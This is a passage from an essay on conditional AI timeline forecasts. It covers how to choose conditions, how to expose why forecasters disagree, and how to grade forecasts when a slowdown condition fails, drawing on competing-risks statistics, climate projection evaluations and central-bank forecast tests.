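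Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worthwhile whatever the timeline, such as employing people who can evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only under a particular assumption about timing. For the second kind, they want decision-makers to state the assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider it. For example, if AI automated more than half of AI research, decision-makers should reconsider any plan that assumes a late date. They don't want such events to trigger an automatic response, since AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy.

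### Choosing conditions worth forecasting

The same RAND report recommends that forecasters build their work around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Its reason is that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell from that figure whether her policy would change it.

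The language models that drafted the report cited some papers that didn't exist, which the researchers say they had to correct. That is a reason to check the report's facts, but anyone can follow the reasoning behind this recommendation, and the example of the government supports it. The report's advice to concentrate on plausible scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities is less convincing. It suits emergency planning, because a plan for a war over Taiwan may be worth having even if the war is unlikely. But the funder can't choose between her projects without at least a rough probability.

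The report also follows its own advice only to a limited extent. It largely assumes that investment and progress will continue on their current path, and it mentions regulation as a possible cause of stagnation without developing the scenario.

A forecaster could choose from countless conditions, so she needs a way to pick the few that matter. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested one method. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on other forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it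 would change their own estimates of the extinction risk.

The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The evidence is thin, because only eight people rated the questions, all fairly skeptical about AI risk, and some of their forecasts were snap judgments. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that meet a weak response, would have reduced their uncertainty about extinction by only about 6%. A popular question about restrictions on computing power would have reduced it by 0.13%. Such restrictions could still be a useful condition for timeline forecasts, since they could delay a milestone by years without much changing a skeptic's estimate of extinction.

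McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures how far the answer to a question would move a person's beliefs on average, not how much it would improve her decisions. A question can score high on one and low on the other. Here are three questions the funder might ask, starting from her unconditional forecast of 33%. The average change in that forecast is a simplified version of their measure.

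| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of arrival by end of 2028 if yes | If no | Average change in forecast | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a treaty halt training? | 5% | 0% | 35% | 3 points | 0 |
| Will companies agree on a long pause? | 30% | 12% | 42% | 13 points | 0 |
| Will AI triple the speed of research by mid-2027? | 20% | 65% | 25% | 13 points | 0.74 |

The treaty would change the forecast the most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it moves the forecast very little on average. The questions about the pause and research speed move it equally. The answer about the pause would not change the funder's decision, because the fast project needs a chance above 44% and neither answer raises it that high. A yes to the question about research speed would make her switch to the fast project.

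The links in a conditional tree don't have to be causal. Someone looking for warning signs can still use them, because they only need to know how likely an outcome is once an event has been observed. A government choosing a policy needs to know how likely the outcome would be if the policy caused the event, and that probability can be different.

### Finding out why forecasters disagree

Conditional questions can also show what a disagreement is about. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes asking several people many conditional questions about the same outcome, then comparing which conditions matter to each person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers an exercise of this kind with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

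In a timeline forecast, for example, Anna might put the chance of a milestone by the end of 2028 at 40%, and Ben at 20%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 40% | 20% |
| If training data doesn't run short | 44% | 23% |
| If nobody slows AI down | 45% | 40% |

Ruling out a data shortage leaves Anna's and Ben's forecasts as far apart as before, but ruling out a slowdown brings them within five points of each other, so they should argue about politics rather than data. If they had published only their full-speed forecasts, which assume no slowdown, nobody would have known that they disagreed about anything important. Readers can use the full-speed forecasts to find the source of the disagreement only if they also have the unconditional ones.

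The method works best when people divide the problem the same way. When they don't, *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing the other person's structure and filling in one's own probabilities.

### Several curves with a probability for each

A forecaster can serve all these readers by publishing a curve for each slowdown scenario, along with the scenario's probability. The invented distribution would look like this.

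| Scenario | Probability | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | April 2027 | October 2028 | mid-2033 |
| Two-year delay | 25% | April 2029 | October 2030 | mid-2035 |
| Ten-year delay | 15% | April 2037 | October 2038 | mid-2043 |
| All scenarios combined | 100% | July 2027 | January 2030 | February 2038 |

The safety team can use the first row, while the funder and the student can use the last. The government can compare the rows if the forecaster worked them out by supposing that each slowdown happens, and the investor can assign a different payoff to each row. A reader who disagrees with the forecaster about politics can substitute her own probabilities. If she thinks there is only a 35% chance of no slowdown, her probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is 0.35 × 55%, or about 19%.

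Forecasting sites already publish something similar. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites users to forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators, then four conditional pairs, each combining the extinction question with one indicator.

The main drawback of conditional forecasts is the extra work. In August, three members of the AI Futures Project each forecast several milestones, and using three scenarios would triple the number of curves they had to update. Combining conditions also multiplies the scenarios, so five yes-or-no conditions produce 32. McCaslin and colleagues, whose project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

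The extra curves will also be less reliable than the first, because a full-speed curve extends trends that researchers can measure today, whereas nobody has observed AI research under a ten-year treaty. Publishing four medians also lets journalists and politicians quote whichever date suits them.

A group that doesn't have time for all this can still add one line to its full-speed curve, such as "we see a 30–50% chance of a slowdown, which would most likely add one to three years". That line would have been enough to stop the funder from choosing the wrong project.

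## How a forecast can be checked when its condition fails

Suppose a forecaster says in 2026 that the Automated Coder (AC) will probably arrive by the end of 2028 if development goes at full speed. In 2027 governments halt large training runs, and AC doesn't arrive until 2036. She can say that her forecast went untested because its condition failed. A rival who thought AC would take until 2034 at full speed can say the same. If any slowdown excuses a late arrival, the delay can't count against either forecast, and readers can't tell which forecaster understood the technology better.

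A slowdown can excuse only a forecast that was too early, because it delays milestones. If AC had arrived in 2028 despite the halt, the rival couldn't have used the halt to excuse a later forecast.

### Two explanations for the same record

Medical researchers have the same problem. If a woman dies of heart disease at 70, nobody will ever know when cancer would have killed her. Statisticians call heart disease and cancer "competing risks". A slowdown and an AI milestone are similar, because if a slowdown begins before the milestone, nobody can observe when the milestone would have arrived at full speed.

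Researchers often estimate the hidden dates by assuming that the risks are independent, so that knowing the date of one event doesn't help predict the date of the other. This is sometimes reasonable. Statistical Horizons, which teaches statistics to researchers, gives the example of a marriage that ends when one spouse dies. Knowing about the death probably doesn't help predict whether the couple would have divorced. The assumption doesn't hold for heart disease and cancer if they share causes, such as smoking.

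In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that researchers can't check this assumption using data on when people died and of what. Independent risks could produce any pattern researchers observe, but so could infinitely many combinations of dependent risks, which can imply different hidden dates. A larger study wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if researchers know the observed frequencies exactly.

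The earlier example of 100 fast and slow worlds shows how this happens. Someone who could visit all 100 worlds at the end of 2028 would find a slowdown in 35, the milestone in 27, and neither in 38, but she couldn't tell how many of the 35 slowdowns had prevented the milestone. At least three explanations would fit these counts.

| Explanation | Slowdowns | Arrivals | Neither | Arrivals prevented by slowdowns | Full-speed chance |
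|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress alarms governments | 35 | 27 | 38 | 28 | 55% |
| Slowdowns have nothing to do with progress | 35 | 27 | 38 | about 15 | 42% |
| Slow progress drives investors away | 35 | 27 | 38 | 5 | 32% |

The slowdowns could have prevented between 0 and 35 arrivals, so the chance of arrival at full speed could be anywhere from 27% to 62%. Real forecasters have even less evidence, because they can observe only one world instead of 100.

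The error can be large. With one set of numbers from Tsiatis's example, half the animals would live for at least 6.9 units of time if a certain disease were the only danger. Researchers who assumed independence would calculate 4.7, even with correct arithmetic.

Extra information about each case, such as a patient's age, can sometimes solve the problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which it does. But this requires many cases that differ, and there will be only one first arrival of AC.

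Tsiatis concluded that researchers would have to study the biology more closely instead of relying on dates of death. For AI, that means looking at how fast the technology was improving before and during the slowdown.

### What annulling a question throws away

Annulling a conditional question when its condition fails, as Metaculus does, seems fair because nobody gains or loses points, but it discards useful evidence.

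Suppose AI companies work at full speed until April 2030, when a treaty halts training, and AC still doesn't exist. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AC would take longer than that, while Lifland gave slightly less than 50%. AC's absence by then would therefore favor Lifland's forecast by nearly five to one, even though nobody would ever learn when AC would have arrived without the treaty. His advantage would be smaller if governments signed the treaty because AC looked close. Medical researchers routinely use partial records like this, counting a patient who leaves a study after five years as having survived for at least five.

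Annulment also skews the remaining scores, for the same reason that conditional markets give the wrong price. In the example of 100 worlds, a forecaster who correctly puts the full-speed chance at 55% will look overconfident, and a rival who wrongly puts it at 42% will score better.

A site could avoid the first problem by scoring each forecast up to the day the slowdown began, but it would still have to decide which day that was.

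### Deciding in advance what counts as a slowdown

Forecasters could prevent some excuses by publishing a rule with the forecast. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is a good test of such a rule because the pause was real and partly deliberate, but too short to matter much.

| Rule | Does a two-week pause at one company break the condition? | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company stops any training for safety reasons | yes | gives almost every forecaster an excuse |
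| A government or treaty halts training | no | ignores voluntary pauses, however long |
| Deliberate slowdowns delay the milestone by three months or more in total | no | somebody has to estimate the delay |

The third rule is the best. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments during its pause, and its rivals kept working, so the pause probably delayed AC by less than two weeks. Because the rule uses a total, it would also catch a series of short pauses that together made a real difference.

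Someone other than the forecaster should estimate the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates such delays itself, so if its dates prove too early, it will have an incentive to raise those estimates.

A good rule would also limit how much of a forecast's error can be attributed to a slowdown. Suppose there is another two-week pause in 2027, and AC arrives in November 2028, a year after Kokotajlo's median. The pause accounts for at most about two weeks of that year. The rest is due to either technical misjudgment or bad luck, since he also thought there was a good chance of later dates.

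### Grading the years before a slowdown

A forecaster who predicts smaller steps on the way to a milestone gives people something to check early. Redwood Research wished Anthropic had done this when predicting powerful AI by early 2027.

*AI 2027* contains many predictions of this kind. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the ones for 2025, before any of the pauses described earlier. They compared how fast each quantity had actually changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

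Lifland and Kokotajlo then used this figure to revise the scenario's dates. The scenario had allowed about 21 months between its publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027, when AI begins to take over AI research. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 32 months, until late 2027. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the date to mid-2028.

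The 65% figure depends on several choices. The group averaged its results by category, such as revenue or computing power. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The grade for METR's time horizon also depended on what the group compared it with. Progress was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

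By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the group had also stopped counting some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. It still counted a survey of public interest in AI, the scenario's biggest miss, though public interest has little to do with how fast the technology improves. Forecasters could avoid disputes over what to count and how to average it by fixing the list of predictions and the averaging method when they publish.

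*AI 2027* was unusually aggressive and overestimated progress, while most other forecasters underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
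|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |

These forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, so a slowdown can't explain their errors. AI company leaders were the main group who were too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. OpenAI's pauses lasted less than a month in total, so they can't account for a delay of up to a year.

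Todd chose which forecasts to examine and graded his own, so his comparison doesn't use a neutral sample. But he reports that two of five formal forecasts were much too slow, while the other three were within the range he had given.

A forecaster who predicts the early steps accurately can still be wrong about the date of the final milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But someone can also expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. According to Epoch AI, how far to trust benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters who disagree about this could predict identical test scores for 2027 and still give dates for AC that are ten years apart. Grading is more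 useful when the early step resembles the milestone, so for AC, the speedup that programmers get from AI is a better choice than a mathematics test.

### How climate scientists corrected for emissions

If the condition fails, a grader can try to work out what the forecaster's model would have predicted under the conditions that occurred. Climate scientists have done this for old projections of global warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that future emissions depend on how people behave, so it makes sense to judge a model's physics separately.

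Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the real warming, and found that 10 of the 17 were consistent with it. Then they corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions. They didn't run the old models again. Instead, they calculated

response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

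for each projection and for the real climate. ΔT is the warming, and ΔF is the increase in "forcing", the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so the formula estimates how much warming a doubling would cause.

For example, suppose a climate model projected 0.9 °C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.8 W/m², and the world warmed by 0.6 °C from an increase of 1.2 W/m². The projection was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing was 0.5 °C per W/m² in both cases, so the model correctly estimated how much warming a given increase in forcing would cause.

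After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction improved the middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projections, which had overestimated warming by about 54%. The scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

The correction failed for another of Hansen's scenarios, which assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, when in fact it kept rising. The scenario came from the same model as the other two, which passed, so the test should have given it a similar result. Hausfather and colleagues conclude that their method works poorly when assumed and real forcing differ dramatically. RealClimate warns that the right correction isn't obvious even for smaller differences, because different influences can warm the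 planet by different amounts and scientists aren't sure how large the real forcing was.

### How economists test central-bank forecasts

Central banks often forecast inflation and growth assuming a certain path for interest rates, even when they expect rates to depart from it. Suppose a bank forecasts 3% inflation if rates stay at 4%, but privately expects to raise them to 5%. It thinks the increase would lower inflation by 0.4 points, so it actually expects 2.6%. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the bank was wrong by 0.1 points, rather than the 0.5 points suggested by its 3% forecast.

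Outsiders don't know the bank's private expectation or how strongly it thinks rates affect inflation. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, estimated both from 85 forecasts by the Federal Reserve and 22 by the Bank of England. They then checked whether the remaining errors were predictable from what the banks knew at the time. Predictable errors would mean a bank had used its information badly.

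They found such errors at both banks when they assumed that the banks expected the same interest rates as financial markets did. Without that assumption, the evidence against the Bank of England disappeared and the evidence against the Federal Reserve weakened. They also found that ignoring the condition can make a good forecast look bad or a bad one look good. In the published version, Faust and Wright (2008) warn that poor forecasting may go unnoticed for longer when banks publish conditional forecasts instead of unconditional ones.

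There is little other research to draw on. Clark and McCracken noted in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (2015) that conditional forecasts were common but few people had studied how to evaluate them.

Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, advise central banks to publish unconditional forecasts first of interest rates, then of inflation and their other goals, and only then conditional forecasts. AI forecasters following this order would publish the chance of a slowdown, then the actual date, then the full-speed date. The AI Futures Project publishes only the full-speed date. But a central bank sets interest rates itself, so it has inside knowledge of its condition that AI forecasters lack about theirs.

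The statistical test would be hard to use for AI milestones. It had little power even with 22 forecasts, and AC will have only one arrival date. The test might work for quantities that forecasters predict every few months, such as revenue or benchmark scores.

### What graders can measure in AI

The climate method could work better, with computing power as the forcing. Suppose a forecaster expects AI companies' computing power to double every six months. She predicts that AI will make programmers 5 times as fast when companies have 8 times as much computing power as today, and 20 times as fast when they have 64 times as much. A law then slows the growth, so that doubling takes a year.

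| After three years | Computing power | Speed of programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Her forecast | 64 times | 20 times |
| What happened | 8 times | 5 times |

The forecaster got the date wrong, but the speed is exactly what she predicted for that amount of computing power. A grader who corrected only for computing power would score her forecast as fully correct.

That would be too generous. She expected companies to reach 8 times today's computing power in 18 months, but they took three years, which gave researchers twice as long to invent better methods. With that extra time, programmers should have been more than 5 times as fast, so she had overestimated the technology. Grading her properly would require measuring how much useful research took place.

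Nobody knows how to measure that well, especially now that AI does some of the research. A grader's verdict could depend entirely on whether she used the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported or METR's estimate that the company's progress had doubled.

Computing power is easier to measure because it comes from physical chips, but companies keep many of the details secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company's training runs in 2025 were substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but they said their uncertainty was extremely wide. A treaty could improve the data, since governments would have to count chips to enforce it. If a company pauses voluntarily, graders may have only its own account.

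Forecasters who publish a working model can also save a copy on the day of the forecast and run it later with the actual growth in computing power and staff, leaving everything else unchanged. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something similar when they ran their model with and without a slowdown in those inputs. If forecasters adjusted other parts of the model after seeing the results, they could make almost any old forecast look good.

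This correction would be fairly reliable after a few months of slower growth, but little more than a guess after a ten-year halt, for the same reason the climate method failed on Hansen's scenario. After such a halt, the best evidence would be how accurate the forecast had been before it.

### When a correct date hides two mistakes

Unconditional forecasts are easier to score. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that AC would arrive by the end of 2030 and it didn't, she scores badly whether the cause was a law or a technical problem. But a good score doesn't show that she understood either the technology or the politics, because her mistakes about the two can cancel out.

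Several climate projections from the 1970s got temperatures about right because two errors nearly cancelled. Their models ignored the heat that oceans absorb, which made them too sensitive to carbon dioxide, and left out other greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too low. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score of all 17 when Hausfather and colleagues compared only temperatures, but the second-worst after they corrected for forcing.

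Suppose a forecaster thinks AC would arrive in 2028 at full speed, but expects a pause to delay it until 2031. No pause happens, the engineering proves harder than she thought, and AC arrives in 2031 anyway. People would reasonably trust her next forecast, even though she was wrong about both the technology and the politics. If she had also published her full-speed date and her chance of a pause, they could have seen both mistakes.
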